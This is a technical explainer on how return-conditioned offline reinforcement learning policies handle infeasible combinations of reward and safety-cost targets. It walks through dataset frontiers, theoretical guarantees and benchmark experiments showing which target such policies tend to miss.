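# Infeasible reward and safety-cost targets in return-conditioned policies

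## Asking a policy for a reward and a safety cost at once

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a machine uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Engineers normally train it to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number that scores each step. A return-conditioned policy also takes as input the total reward the user wants over the whole episode, so the user can change its behaviour without retraining it. For tasks in which some behaviour is dangerous, researchers have added another input, the total safety cost the user will allow. The operator of a delivery robot might then ask for 90 units of reward at a safety cost of at most 10.

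The person setting the targets can ask for a combination of reward and safety cost that the training data never contained. The policy has no way to reject the request or flag a problem, because it only outputs actions. It acts until the episode ends, and by then the reward is below its target, the cost is above its target, or both. People who build these policies disagree about which target is missed and what designers should do about it.

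### Learning from recordings

Policies of this kind learn offline. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes this as learning from a fixed, limited dataset that arbitrary other policies produced, without exploring or collecting more data. The dataset consists of trajectories, each of which records one episode. For each step, a trajectory holds the state (the situation), the action, the reward and, in safety problems, the cost. The cost is never negative. Often it is 1 on a step where the machine breaks a rule, such as crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit, and 0 on every other step.

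Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* that a learner that explores will sometimes do something dangerous while learning that it is dangerous. Learning from recorded data avoids that risk during training, but not afterwards.

Write R(τ) for the total reward of a trajectory τ, C(τ) for its total cost, and κ (kappa) for the cost limit. The constrained problem is then to find the policy that solves

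maximize E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

where E stands for the average over the episodes that the policy generates. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pose the problem in this form, and more recent work such as Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keeps it unchanged.

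The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy that incurs no cost in half of its episodes and a cost of 20 in the other half satisfies a limit of 10. Keswani and colleagues regard this as a weakness, because a bound on aggregate violations does not address what happens in any particular state. They use a stricter definition, under which a state is feasible only if some policy can satisfy the constraint at every later step. Most work on return-conditioned policies uses the average.

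Before researchers applied return-conditioning to this problem, they usually fixed the cost limit κ in advance and penalized cost with a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which training raises whenever the estimated cost exceeds κ. Liu and colleagues see two difficulties with doing this offline. First, the cost estimate comes from recordings of other policies, so it is likely to be biased. A bias in the reward estimate may do no harm, since the best policy stays the best if every estimate shifts by the same amount. But the cost estimate is compared with a fixed limit, so a small underestimate makes the policy unsafe and a small overestimate makes it too cautious. Second, a user who wants a new limit has to train a new policy.

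### From a requested return to an action

Decision Transformer suggested a way to avoid retraining, although it was not designed with safety in mind. It treats control as a prediction task. For every step of every recorded trajectory, Chen and colleagues computed the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the recorded action from the recent states, actions and returns-to-go. The network learns what the recorded policies did in a given situation when a given amount of reward was still to come.

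To use the trained network, the user enters a desired return. The network predicts the action that would go with that return, the machine carries it out, and the program subtracts the reward just earned from the target before the network predicts the next action.

A toy case in the same paper shows why this can work. The task is to find the shortest path through a graph, with a reward of −1 for every step away from the goal, and the training data contain only random walks. Most of these walks are bad, but from each node some reached the goal quickly, and the model produced optimal paths by generating the highest possible return at each node. On standard benchmarks, the requested and achieved returns were strongly correlated, and on Pong and two simulated walking tasks they matched almost exactly. On Seaquest, another Atari game, requesting a return above the best in the data could produce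 a return higher than any recorded. Such a request therefore does not always fail, at least when the policy has only one target to meet.

Decision Transformer's performance seems to come more from conditioning on a return than from the transformer. Emmons and colleagues replaced the transformer with a small ordinary network that receives only the current state and the desired return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that this version matches Decision Transformer on most of the locomotion datasets in a common benchmark.

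### The second figure and the countdown

To extend the idea to safety, one computes a cost-to-go, the sum of the costs from the present step to the end, and feeds it to the network beside the return-to-go. *SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early example. It defines the cost-to-go as a sum over later steps of the recording, but also describes it as the cost that the agent "can still afford". The first is the cost that a past episode went on to incur, while the second is a ceiling that a future episode may stay well below. Much of the later disagreement comes from switching between these two meanings.

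In SaFormer, the user sets a cost limit and the network then proposes a return-to-go. In the Constrained Decision Transformer of Liu and colleagues, the user sets both, so the two targets can conflict. In their example, a return-to-go of 80 and a cost-to-go of 10 mean that the agent should earn a reward of 80 and incur a cost of at most 10.

After each step the program updates both figures:

Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ − rₜ and Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ − cₜ

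Here Rₜ and Cₜ are the return-to-go and cost-to-go at step t, and rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost from that step. Suppose the user asks for a total reward of 90 and a total cost of 10, and the first action brings a reward of 4 and a cost of 1. The network then chooses its second action with 86 and 9 as inputs. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026), a method for tasks with several safety limits, uses the same countdown and keeps a separate cost-to-go for each limit. The countdown requires the environment to report reward and cost immediately at every step, a requirement that Liu and colleagues list among the limitations of their method.

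In a recording, the return-to-go and cost-to-go always end at exactly zero because they were calculated from the rewards and costs that followed. At deployment, they start at the requested totals and reach zero only if the policy hits both. If the policy exceeds the requested cost, the cost-to-go turns negative, which cannot happen in the recordings because costs are never negative.

To compare results across different limits, researchers divide a policy's cost by its limit to get the normalized cost. A policy that incurs a cost of 15 under a limit of 10 has a normalized cost of 1.5, and anything above 1 is a violation. A tiny constant in the formula prevents division by zero when the limit is 0. Most of the experiments use DSRL, a public benchmark released with *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). It has 38 simulated robot and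 driving tasks and over 75,000 recorded trajectories.

### The frontiers of a dataset

Whether a request conflicts with the data depends on which combinations of cost and reward the data contain. In the Constrained Decision Transformer paper, Liu and colleagues plot every trajectory as a point, with its total cost on one axis and its total reward on the other, and define three functions on the resulting cloud. Each takes a cost κ and returns a reward:

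- PF(κ), the Pareto frontier, is the highest reward of any trajectory whose cost is at most κ.
- RF(κ), the reward frontier, is the highest reward of any trajectory whose cost is exactly κ.
- IPF(κ), the inverse Pareto frontier, is the highest reward of any trajectory whose cost is at least κ.

An invented dataset of five trajectories shows how they differ. In the last three columns, κ equals each trajectory's own cost.

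| Trajectory | Cost | Reward | PF | IPF | PF − IPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | 40 | 95 | −55 |
| B | 5 | 60 | 60 | 95 | −35 |
| C | 10 | 55 | 60 | 95 | −35 |
| D | 20 | 85 | 85 | 95 | −10 |
| E | 30 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 |

The table has no RF column because each cost occurs only once, so RF equals the reward. At a limit of 10, trajectories A, B and C qualify for PF, and B has the highest reward of these, so PF is 60. Only C has a cost of exactly 10, so RF is 55. C, D and E have costs of 10 or more, and E has the highest reward of these, so IPF is 95.

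PF can never fall as the limit rises, because a looser limit only adds trajectories. RF can fall, and here it drops from 60 to 55 between costs 5 and 10. Real datasets show the same unevenness, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the limited number of samples. RF is also undefined for any cost that never occurred, such as 12, where PF is still 60.

The further PF falls below IPF, the more reward there is to gain in the data by breaking the limit. If PF(κ) = IPF(κ) + ε, the dataset is, in the paper's term, ε-reducible with respect to κ. At limit 10, the gap is 60 − 95 = −35. Some trajectory beyond the limit earns 35 more than the best one within it, and a learner that only maximizes reward will tend to imitate that trajectory. Deleting D and E lowers IPF at 10 to 55 and changes the gap to +5. The most rewarding remaining trajectory is then also safe, so the problem "reduces" to ordinary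 offline learning with no cost limit.

Liu and colleagues tried roughly this deletion on two robot tasks, Ant-Run and Drone-Run. They removed the trajectories that combined high reward with a cost above the limit, which turned the gap from negative to positive in both datasets, and trained three standard offline methods that do not account for cost. The average normalized cost of Decision Transformer fell from 3.58 to 0.97, and that of a second method, BCQ, from 4.2 to 0.85. Decision Transformer was still unsafe on Drone-Run, with a cost of 1.03, but the drop in average cost supports their conjecture that a smaller ε makes the problem harder. The measure is useful only for comparing datasets within one task, and a few lucky outliers can distort it.

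### Exact costs and limits, infeasible and impossible pairs

A request for reward 90 at cost 10 is infeasible under any definition, because none of the five trajectories earns 90 at a cost below 30, and the best reward within the cost limit is 60. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the range of valid pairs is inherently limited, so a user who asks for a high reward and a low cost will easily choose a pair outside it.

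The Constrained Decision Transformer paper defines a pair with reward target ρ and cost limit κ as infeasible when ρ > RF(κ). A request for reward 58 at cost 10 is therefore infeasible, because RF(10) is 55. Yet B would satisfy the user, since it earned 60 at a cost of 5, which is more reward than requested at half the permitted cost. In practice the error may be fairly harmless. When a pair is infeasible, the paper's remedy is to relabel a recorded trajectory with the requested totals. It uses the best trajectory with a cost of at most 10, so it finds B anyway.

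The slip comes from reading "cost 10" in two ways. RF treats 10 as an exact target, which only C meets. PF treats it as a limit, so A and B also qualify. The constrained problem intends a limit. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes cost as determining whether a policy is feasible and reward as ranking the feasible policies. But a network that learns to match recorded cost totals receives the figure 10 together with the actions of C, which gives it little basis for associating 10 with B. The limit reading is the right one for judging requests. A pair is infeasible when ρ > PF(κ), that is, when no recorded trajectory earned at least ρ at a cost of at most κ. By that definition, 58 at cost 10 is feasible and 90 at cost 10 is not.

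Under this definition, whether a pair is infeasible depends on the dataset. Some policy may still be able to satisfy an infeasible pair in the environment. To call the pair impossible, meaning that no policy could satisfy it, one would need the Pareto front over all possible policies, which is how *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) defines the term. A dataset's Pareto front covers only the recorded behavior.

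Suppose that A and E pass through the same state halfway through the episode. Up to that point E has earned 60 at a cost of 5, and it then earns another 35 at a cost of 25. A earned only 10 in its first half, but 30 in its second half at no cost. If the environment is deterministic, a policy that follows E to the shared state and A from there on earns 90 at a cost of 5. The request for 90 at cost 10 is therefore possible in this environment, although it is infeasible in the data. Hu and colleagues aim for this kind of "stitching" of safe segments from otherwise unsafe trajectories. In another environment, where the two paths never meet and high reward always requires dangerous speed, the same five pairs of totals could arise but the request would be impossible, so the totals alone are not enough to tell whether it can be met.

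Liu and colleagues state two assumptions. The first is that the dataset is clean and reproducible, so that some policy can reliably repeat any trajectory in it. The best policy under limit κ then earns at least PF(κ). The second, which they add in an appendix when interpreting the ε gap, is that a learner can hardly do better than PF, which makes PF an upper bound as well. The stitched path above violates the second assumption, and a lucky trajectory can violate the first. If B was a lucky outcome of a policy that usually earns 45 at a cost of 12, the dataset contains a reward of 60 at a cost of 5, but there may be no policy that achieves this on average.

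A further complication is that PF is based on single trajectories, while the constrained problem limits expected cost. If all five trajectories are reproducible, a policy can repeat B in two episodes out of three and D in the third. Its average cost is (5 + 5 + 20) / 3 = 10, and its average reward is (60 + 60 + 85) / 3, or about 68. A request for a reward of 65 at cost 10 is infeasible when judged by single trajectories, but this policy satisfies it in expectation, with a cost of twice the limit in every third episode.

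## Why training does not determine the answer to an infeasible pair

A policy that receives a request for 90 reward at cost 10 will choose some action, whatever the recordings contain. To see what governs that choice, start with training. The engineers minimize a loss that adds up, over all recorded steps, how improbable the network made the recorded action:

loss = − Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, Rₜ, Cₜ)

Here π(a | s, R, C) is the probability that the network assigns to action a in state s when the return-to-go is R and the cost-to-go is C. Every term in the loss uses totals that some trajectory went on to produce. Two networks can therefore agree on every recorded pair, and so have the same loss, but choose opposite actions for a return of 90 at a cost of 10.

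### The ideal policy divides zero by zero

More recordings of the same behavior would not settle the matter. Suppose there were infinitely many, and a network flexible enough to fit them perfectly. Bai and colleagues use Bayes' rule to write down the policy that this network would learn. For a reward target ρ and a cost figure κ it is

π(a | s, ρ, κ) = β(a | s) × P(ρ, κ | s, a) / P(ρ, κ | s)

The term β(a | s) is how often the recorded policies took action a in state s. P(ρ, κ | s, a) is the probability that the episode then produces exactly reward ρ and cost κ, and P(ρ, κ | s) is the same probability averaged over the actions the recorded policies might have taken. The ideal policy thus starts from the recorded policies' action frequencies and shifts towards actions that more often led to the requested pair.

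Three of the five invented trajectories in the earlier table, B, D and E, make a small example. In the first state, a safe action leads to B (reward 60, cost 5). A risky action leads to D (reward 85, cost 20) or E (reward 95, cost 30) with equal probability, depending on what the recorded policy did later. The recorded policies took the two actions equally often.

If the user requests 85 at cost 20, the risky action gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1 and the safe action gets 0.5 × 0 / 0.25 = 0. The policy correctly takes the risky action every time. If the user requests 90 at cost 10, that pair has probability zero after either action, so the formula gives 0/0 for both, which is undefined.

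The formula can also have a zero denominator for a feasible pair. For example, no trajectory has totals of exactly reward 60 and cost 10, even though B satisfies that request at a cost below 10. But a zero denominator does less harm when the nearby recorded trajectories all take the same action.

### Networks outside their data

The formula comes from Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), who derived it for a single return in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* They also noticed that it can leave the ideal policy undefined for a return that is achievable. In one of their examples, every recording from a certain starting state ends with a return of 0, although half of them pass through a second state from which other recordings earn 1. A policy could earn 1 by following the first recordings to the second state and the other recordings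 from there. But no recording from the starting state earned 1, so the ideal policy for that return is undefined there.

A real network always outputs an action, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues allowed that it might extrapolate to the right one. They tested this with a simulated point that had to get around a wall to a goal. In one dataset, the recordings from the starting area moved upwards without reaching the goal, while others began at the side and reached it. Given a return that no recording from the start had earned, the small network of Emmons and colleagues did almost as well as methods that learn the value of individual steps. When they added recordings that left the starting area to the right, away from the useful route, the network failed. They concluded that the requested return had not guided it in the first dataset either. The policy "simply defaults to the behavior", they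 wrote, and in the first dataset that behavior happened to lead somewhere useful. Decision Transformer failed even on the first dataset. It conditions on the whole history, and from the starting area it reproduced the recordings that carried on to the top.

Other experiments with a single return turned out differently. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance follows the request up to about the best recorded return and drops steeply beyond it, and that the size of the problem depends on both the quality of the data and the architecture of the policy. Decision Transformer did not show this drop on Seaquest. Sparse data can also cause errors within the recorded range. In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the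 highest-return trajectories from two datasets of simulated walking robots. Decision Transformer then often strayed from the requested return in ranges where few recordings remained.

With one target, all these outcomes amount to more reward or less. Once there are two, the network's extrapolation also decides which target suffers.

### How smoothing sets a priority

The following calculation is an illustration and not a model of how transformers generalize. Suppose a policy replaces the probability of an exact match with a smoothed count, in which near misses also score. A recorded outcome whose reward differs from the request by ΔR and whose cost differs by ΔC gets the weight

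exp(−½ [(ΔR / w_R)² + (ΔC / w_C)²])

The widths w_R and w_C set how quickly the weight falls as reward and cost move away from the request. This is Gaussian smoothing, and it gives a definite answer to every request. For 90 at cost 10, the weights are:

| Outcome | ΔR | ΔC | Weight with both widths 10 | Weight with cost width 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (safe action) | 30 | 5 | 0.0098 | 0.00049 |
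| D (risky action) | 5 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.0000033 |
| E (risky action) | 5 | 20 | 0.12 | practically 0 |

With both widths at 10, the risky action has an average weight of about 0.33, compared with 0.0098 for the safe action. Since the recorded policies took both actions equally often, the smoothed policy takes the risky one about 97% of the time. It comes close to the reward target but breaks the cost limit.

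If the cost width is narrowed to 2 and the reward width stays at 10, the cost gaps of D and E count for much more, and the safe action gets over 99% of the probability. The data and the request are the same, but this policy stays within the cost limit and misses the reward target by 30. The two actions are equally likely at a cost width of about 3.2.

Narrowing the cost width from 10 to 2 has the same effect as multiplying all cost figures by 5 before training. So an engineer who rescales the inputs, perhaps only to make training run smoothly, also decides whether reward or safety comes first.

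Even with sharper smoothing, the answer depends on the ratio of the two widths. If both widths shrink towards zero and stay equal, the probability of the risky action approaches 1, because D is the nearest outcome to the request. If they shrink with the cost width always at one fifth of the reward width, the nearest outcome is B and the probability of the safe action approaches 1. The 0/0 in the formula therefore has no single limit that a better network could converge to. Very wide smoothing gives every outcome nearly the same weight, so the policy nearly reproduces the half-and-half split in the recorded data, much like the default that Brandfonbrener and colleagues observed.

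The feasible request for reward 60 at cost 10 is far less sensitive to the widths. The safe action gets over 98% with both widths at 10 and over 99% with the cost width at 2. B is close to the request in both reward and cost, so their relative importance hardly matters.

A transformer has no fixed widths and learns its own measure of how similar two requests are. That measure depends on the architecture, the input scaling and the course of training, and the training data has no example of an infeasible pair to correct it.

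### The countdown widens the mismatch

So far the policy has made one choice, but in use it chooses again after every update of the countdown. Suppose it takes the safe action and then follows B, which earns its reward and incurs its cost at a constant rate.

| Share of episode completed | Reward still requested | Reward B can still deliver | Ratio | Cost still allowed | Cost B still incurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
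| 0 | 90 | 60 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 60 | 30 | 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 9/10 | 36 | 6 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The shortfall stays at 30 throughout, since subtraction lowers the request and B's remaining reward equally, but fewer steps remain in which to make it up. By nine-tenths of the way, the request is six times what B can still deliver. The unspent cost also grows relative to what B needs, from twice as much to eleven times as much. A network that learned to match recorded totals associates a large cost-to-go with actions that went on to incur a large cost.

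This drift can reverse a priority that favored safety at the start. Take the cost width of 2 again, and assume that the agent can leave B at any point for the corresponding remainder of D or E. Assume also that reward and cost accrue at an even rate, and that recorded policies in the same state stayed or switched equally often. Halfway through the episode, the request is for a reward of 60 at cost 7.5. The rest of D offers 42.5 at cost 10, while the rest of B offers 30 at cost 2.5. The smoothed policy now takes the risky action with a probability of about 99%, although at the start it took the safe one with nearly the same probability. The risky action becomes the more likely choice a little before one fifth of the way through the episode.

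An agent that begins on the risky course has a different problem. If cost accrues evenly on D, the agent uses up its allowance of 10 halfway through. From then on its cost-to-go is negative, a value that never appears in the recordings.

Whether a request is reasonable can thus change during an episode. Pei and colleagues, who use a similar countdown for a single return, define feasibility separately for each decision. A target is feasible if actions that can be evaluated from the data have expected returns arbitrarily close to it. They prove error bounds for single decisions. For whole episodes, they expect closer agreement only as a trend, because chance events and small errors accumulate from step to step.

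### A guarantee that needs the pair to occur

Bai and colleagues prove a theorem about when such a policy does meet its targets. It concerns the ideal policy, with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, and it rests on three assumptions:

- Joint coverage: from every starting state, the recorded behavior produces exactly the requested reward and cost together with probability at least α, where α is greater than 0.
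- Near-determinism: at each step, the reward, the cost or the next state departs from a fixed function of the state and action with probability at most ε.
- Consistency: the targets fall at each step by the reward and cost that the action brings, as they do in the countdown.

For an episode of H steps, the expected reward then falls short of its target by at most

K × ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where K is an unspecified constant. To get a feeling for the size, take K = 1, 100 steps, a reward of at most 1 per step, and one surprise in every 10,000 steps. If one recorded episode in ten produced the requested pair, the bound is 0.0001 × 12 × 10,000 = 12. If only one in a thousand did, the bound is 1,002, which is more than any policy could miss by in this environment. The theorem still holds but no longer excludes anything.

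Bai and colleagues conclude that combining a high reward target with a low cost target is unreliable in practice when safe, rewarding trajectories are scarce. They give this as a reason to add training signals beyond imitation. They also note that the proof extends to more than two targets. But each added target can only lower the probability that all of them occur together, which weakens the guarantee.

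An infeasible pair has α = 0, which violates the first assumption and leaves 1/α undefined. The result therefore does not predict a large error for such a pair, or an error in either direction. In a fully deterministic environment, where ε = 0, the bound is zero for every positive α, so the ideal policy exactly meets a pair that occurred even once in a billion episodes, but it is undefined for a pair that never occurred.

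Actual training does not reach this ideal, and low coverage then causes problems even without chance events. For a single return, Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the gap between the ideal policy and a trained one by a quantity proportional to √L / α. Here L measures how far the trained action probabilities are from the ideal ones on average, and the requested return is assumed to have a probability of at least α in every state. With the same training error, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the bound a hundred times looser. They also construct a deterministic environment with four states and episodes of H steps, in which the policy is steered towards the better first action only if the requested return exceeds H/2. The recorded behavior produces such returns with a probability of at most 10^(−H/2). For an episode of 20 steps, that is one in ten billion, so a dataset of ordinary size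 would almost certainly contain no example.

### Which side of the cost target the theorem limits

Bai and colleagues state the cost half of the theorem in the same form as the reward half, with target minus realized total on the left:

target cost − expected cost ≤ K × ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Suppose the target is 10 and the policy incurs a cost of 50. The left side is −40, which is below any positive bound, so the inequality holds, as it would at a cost of 5,000. As printed, the inequality limits only how far the policy's cost can fall below the target, which a user who wants a safe policy has no reason to limit.

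The appendix suggests that this is a slip in the statement rather than a limit of the argument. There, Bai and colleagues prove the reward half in full and write that the cost half "proceeds analogously". The reward proof splits the error into two parts, one from departures from deterministic behavior and one from action sequences that miss the requested totals. It bounds each part by multiplying a small probability by the largest possible absolute difference. The same steps would therefore bound expected cost minus target cost, with a constant that grows with the highest possible cost per step. Bai and colleagues evidently intend this reading, since they describe the theorem as showing that expected cost tracks its target.

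The inequality takes its form from the single-return theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, which has the same factor ε(1/α + 2)H². Their theorem limits how far the return can fall below its target, which is the failure that matters for reward. For cost, the harmful failure is exceeding the target.

Even with the sign corrected, the theorem treats the cost target as an exact total rather than a limit, so a cost below the target also counts as an error.

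### When each target is common but the pair never occurs

Hu and colleagues prove a related theorem with a weaker assumption about the data. They require that the recorded behavior reaches the reward target and the cost target, each with positive probability, but not that it ever reaches both in one episode. Their cost bound does limit how far the policy's cost can exceed that of an optimal policy, which is the useful direction. Both bounds include a term for the improvement that Hu and colleagues assume from training with learned estimates of reward and cost.

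Separate coverage is much easier to satisfy than joint coverage. Suppose half the episodes in a dataset earn a reward of 90 at cost 30, and the other half earn 40 at cost 10. A reward of 90 and a cost of 10 each have probability ½, so the dataset covers both targets well separately. But it has no joint coverage of the pair, because no episode achieves both.

A single decision shows why the weaker assumption cannot support both bounds at once. Suppose a risky action earns 1 at cost 1 and a safe action earns 0 at cost 0. The recorded policies take each action half the time, and outcomes are deterministic, so ε = 0. The user requests a reward of 1 and a cost of 0. Setting aside the improvement from the learned estimates, the bounds compare reward with the highest achievable and cost with the lowest achievable. No policy can satisfy both, because the reward bound requires always taking the risky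 action and the cost bound requires always taking the safe one. The single-return argument is sound for a policy that conditions on reward alone or on cost alone, but it does not carry over to a policy that conditions on both.

In a remark after the proof, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they analyze reward and cost separately, and that a single setting of the targets may not achieve the best of both. Their analysis assumes that each step's reward and cost are either 0 or 1, and they describe it as an explanation in a stylized setting rather than a full account of deep networks.

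Separate coverage of the two targets guarantees joint coverage only when the shares of recorded episodes that reach each target add up to more than 100%. For example, if 70% reach the reward target and 60% reach the cost target, at least 30% must reach both. Ambitious requests rarely meet this condition, because few episodes are likely to reach a reward target near the top of the data, and few are likely to reach a cost target near the bottom. When the shares add up to 100% or less, they do not determine whether any episode reached both targets.

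## Which of the two targets is given up in experiments

Neither the training loss nor the theorems determine what a policy does with an infeasible pair of reward and cost targets, so this has to be tested experimentally. Liu and colleagues did not expect a uniform answer. They write that if the reward target is slightly above what the data offer at the requested cost, it is hard to determine whether the policy will reach the reward target and exceed the cost limit, or stay within the limit and earn less reward. In the relevant experiments, researchers train a policy once, change one or both of its targets, and measure the resulting reward and cost.

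### Raising the reward target

Liu and colleagues held the cost target fixed and raised the reward target. They compared their Constrained Decision Transformer with a copy trained without relabelled data, which are extra examples that pair infeasible requests with safe recorded behavior. In both policies, the reward rose with the target at first and then levelled off. The cost stayed within the limit for the policy trained with relabelled data, but kept rising and eventually passed the limit for the copy.

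Once the second policy's reward had levelled off, setting a higher reward target increased the safety cost without increasing the reward, so this was not a trade of safety for reward.

The same paper tests DT-Cost, a simpler policy that adds a cost-to-go input to Decision Transformer and none of the other changes. The cost limit was 10. Rewards are scaled so that the worst recorded trajectory is 0 and the best is 100. The last column is the gap between PF and IPF from the first section, as a share of the highest recorded reward.

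| Task | Reward of DT-Cost | Normalized cost of DT-Cost | Extra reward beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 91.69 | 1.32 | 4.0% |
| Car-Circle | 89.08 | 2.14 | 5.6% |
| Drone-Circle | 78.09 | 2.38 | 20.8% |
| Drone-Run | 72.30 | 4.43 | 28.1% |
| Car-Run | 100.67 | 11.83 | 0.5% |

DT-Cost exceeded the limit on all five tasks. On the first four, the violation was larger when more extra reward was available, as we would expect if the reward target were causing the violations. But four tasks is a small sample, and Liu and colleagues warn against comparing this gap between tasks.

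Car-Run does not fit the pattern. DT-Cost had a normalized cost of 11.83 there, a total of about 118 in a 200-step episode, and earned more reward than any recording. It had very little reward to gain by exceeding the cost limit, because the data contain almost the same reward within the limit. A policy that imitated all the recordings had a normalized cost of only 0.01. DT-Cost's high cost may be partly due to always taking a single predicted action instead of sampling one, since a Constrained Decision Transformer modified to do the same reached a normalized cost of 17.53 on this task, even with relabelled data.

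Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, found a milder version of the same effect. On their Car-Run dataset, a policy that imitated every recording kept the cost below 1, while a Constrained Decision Transformer with a cost target of 10 incurred 11.7. They attribute the violation to the policy extrapolating from its return input, since the data alone did not lead to unsafe behavior. A policy can therefore incur high cost by extrapolating beyond its data, even where reward and safety hardly conflict.

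### Varying both targets at once

Comparing the influence of the two targets requires varying both. Xue, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Adaptable Safe Policy Learning from Multi-task Data with Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer*, using PointButton1, a task where a simulated robot must press the right buttons without touching obstacles. They gave a Constrained Decision Transformer every combination of four reward targets and four cost targets. Reward and cost both changed considerably with the reward target, but cost hardly changed with the cost target. They conclude that the policy tends to prioritize reward.

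Such a comparison depends on how much each target is changed. A change from a low to a high reward target may cover most of the recorded range, while a change in the cost target may cover only a small part. Still, a user who lowers the cost target expects the cost to fall, and here it barely did. The policy's normalized cost on PointButton1, averaged over limits of 10, 20, 40 and 80, was 5.16.

Xue and colleagues repeated the cost sweep on four tasks with limits of up to 100, and the policy failed to adapt to the limit on three of the tasks. Its average normalized cost over the four limits above was 1.71 on PointGoal1 and 1.42 on PointPush1, but 0.55 on PointCircle1, where the robot has to circle inside a boundary.

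### Where cost follows its target

Liu and colleagues had earlier found the opposite. They kept the reward target fixed and varied the cost target on their five tasks. The cost of the Constrained Decision Transformer correlated strongly with the cost target and stayed below it. When they set cost targets higher than any cost in the data, the policy's cost levelled off and its reward did not drop. A simpler policy that received only the state and the cost limit did worse in this range. Its cost rose sharply on Car-Run, and its reward fell on the other tasks.

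These higher cost targets exceed every cost in the data, so every recorded trajectory satisfies them. The pair of targets is therefore feasible unless the reward target exceeds every recorded reward. The test shows that the policy does not raise its cost to match a generous limit, but not what it does when the limit is too strict for the requested reward.

Haroon and Fleming moved the cost target downwards. They trained a Constrained Decision Transformer on each of 20 tasks and ran it with cost targets from the task's limit down to a fifth of it, for 100 episodes at each setting. Six of the tasks show the range of results:

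| Task | Cost limit | Cost at target 5 | Cost at target 10 | Cost at target = limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 20 | 6.9 | 11.4 | 21.5 |
| PointCircle2 | 25 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 32.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 40.9 | 38.8 | 37.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 25 | 51.7 | 53.0 | 64.8 |
| PointButton1 | 25 | 100.4 | 101.0 | 101.2 |

On Swimmer, the cost followed the target closely. On CarGoal1, where the robot has to reach a series of goals, the cost moved slightly in the opposite direction from the target. The policy exceeded the cost limit at every target on all eight Goal and Button tasks. On each of the other twelve tasks, at least one target brought the cost within the limit, but a target below the limit was not always low enough. On BallRun, with a limit of 10, a target of 5 led to a cost of 13.3, and only a target of 2 brought the cost within the limit, at 7.4.

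Whether the cost responds to its target is separate from whether it stays within the limit. On PointGoal2, lowering the cost target reduced the cost by a fifth, but the cost was still twice the limit. On HalfCheetah, the cost hardly changed with the target and was always within the limit.

The same distinction applies to *Safe-CDT* (2026), which concludes from a sweep of 150 runs that the cost-to-go is a usable control when a policy moves to a new environment. A control can be usable in this sense even if the cost stays above the limit. The paper reports a mean cost of 8.56 against a limit of 30 on its main pair of environments, but it obtained that result with its own scheduling of the targets and some retraining. On other pairs, safety depended on the environment.

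Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested more demanding targets by setting the reward target to the highest recorded reward. This makes a pair of targets infeasible unless the trajectory with that reward also had a low cost. As they varied the cost target, some policies exceeded it, some stayed far below it, and some did one or the other depending on the target. At a cost limit of 20, the policy was safe on seven of nine tasks, so asking for the maximum reward does not by itself make a policy unsafe.

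The misses also differed between trained policies. Wachi and colleagues offer a partial explanation in a theorem about target pairs that the data cover. For these pairs, the difference between requested and achieved totals is mainly a random term that averages zero over possible datasets and shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories. Whether a policy overshoots or undershoots a target therefore depends partly on which trajectories were recorded. Like the guarantee of Bai and colleagues, the theorem does not cover pairs that the recorded behavior could never produce.

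### Why the results differ

The Constrained Decision Transformer uses relabelling, yet its cost followed the target in some sweeps and not in others, so relabelling cannot explain the difference. The kind of task is a much better predictor. Liu and colleagues used only Run and Circle tasks. Haroon and Fleming found that the cost target could keep the policy safe on Run, Circle and velocity tasks, but not on Goal and Button tasks. Xue and colleagues found a similar split, with safe results on only one of their four tasks, PointCircle1.

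Haroon and Fleming explain the division by the data. They argue that requesting a lower cost cannot produce trajectories that the data never demonstrated. This is only partly right, because the Goal and Button data do contain low-cost behavior. When they imitated only the safe trajectories, the resulting policies stayed within the cost limit on seven of the eight tasks. On CarGoal1 that policy earned about 10 at a cost of 9, while the Constrained Decision Transformer earned about 26 at a cost of 38. The data seem to lack trajectories that earn 26 at low cost. If the reward target was near the top of the data, as is usual, the two targets were infeasible together and the Constrained Decision Transformer met the reward target.

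Another of their experiments supports this reading. They retrained the Constrained Decision Transformer on a selection of mostly safe trajectories, and on CarGoal1 its cost fell to 6.8 and its reward to 7.5. With most of the costly examples gone, the policy missed the reward target instead of the cost target.

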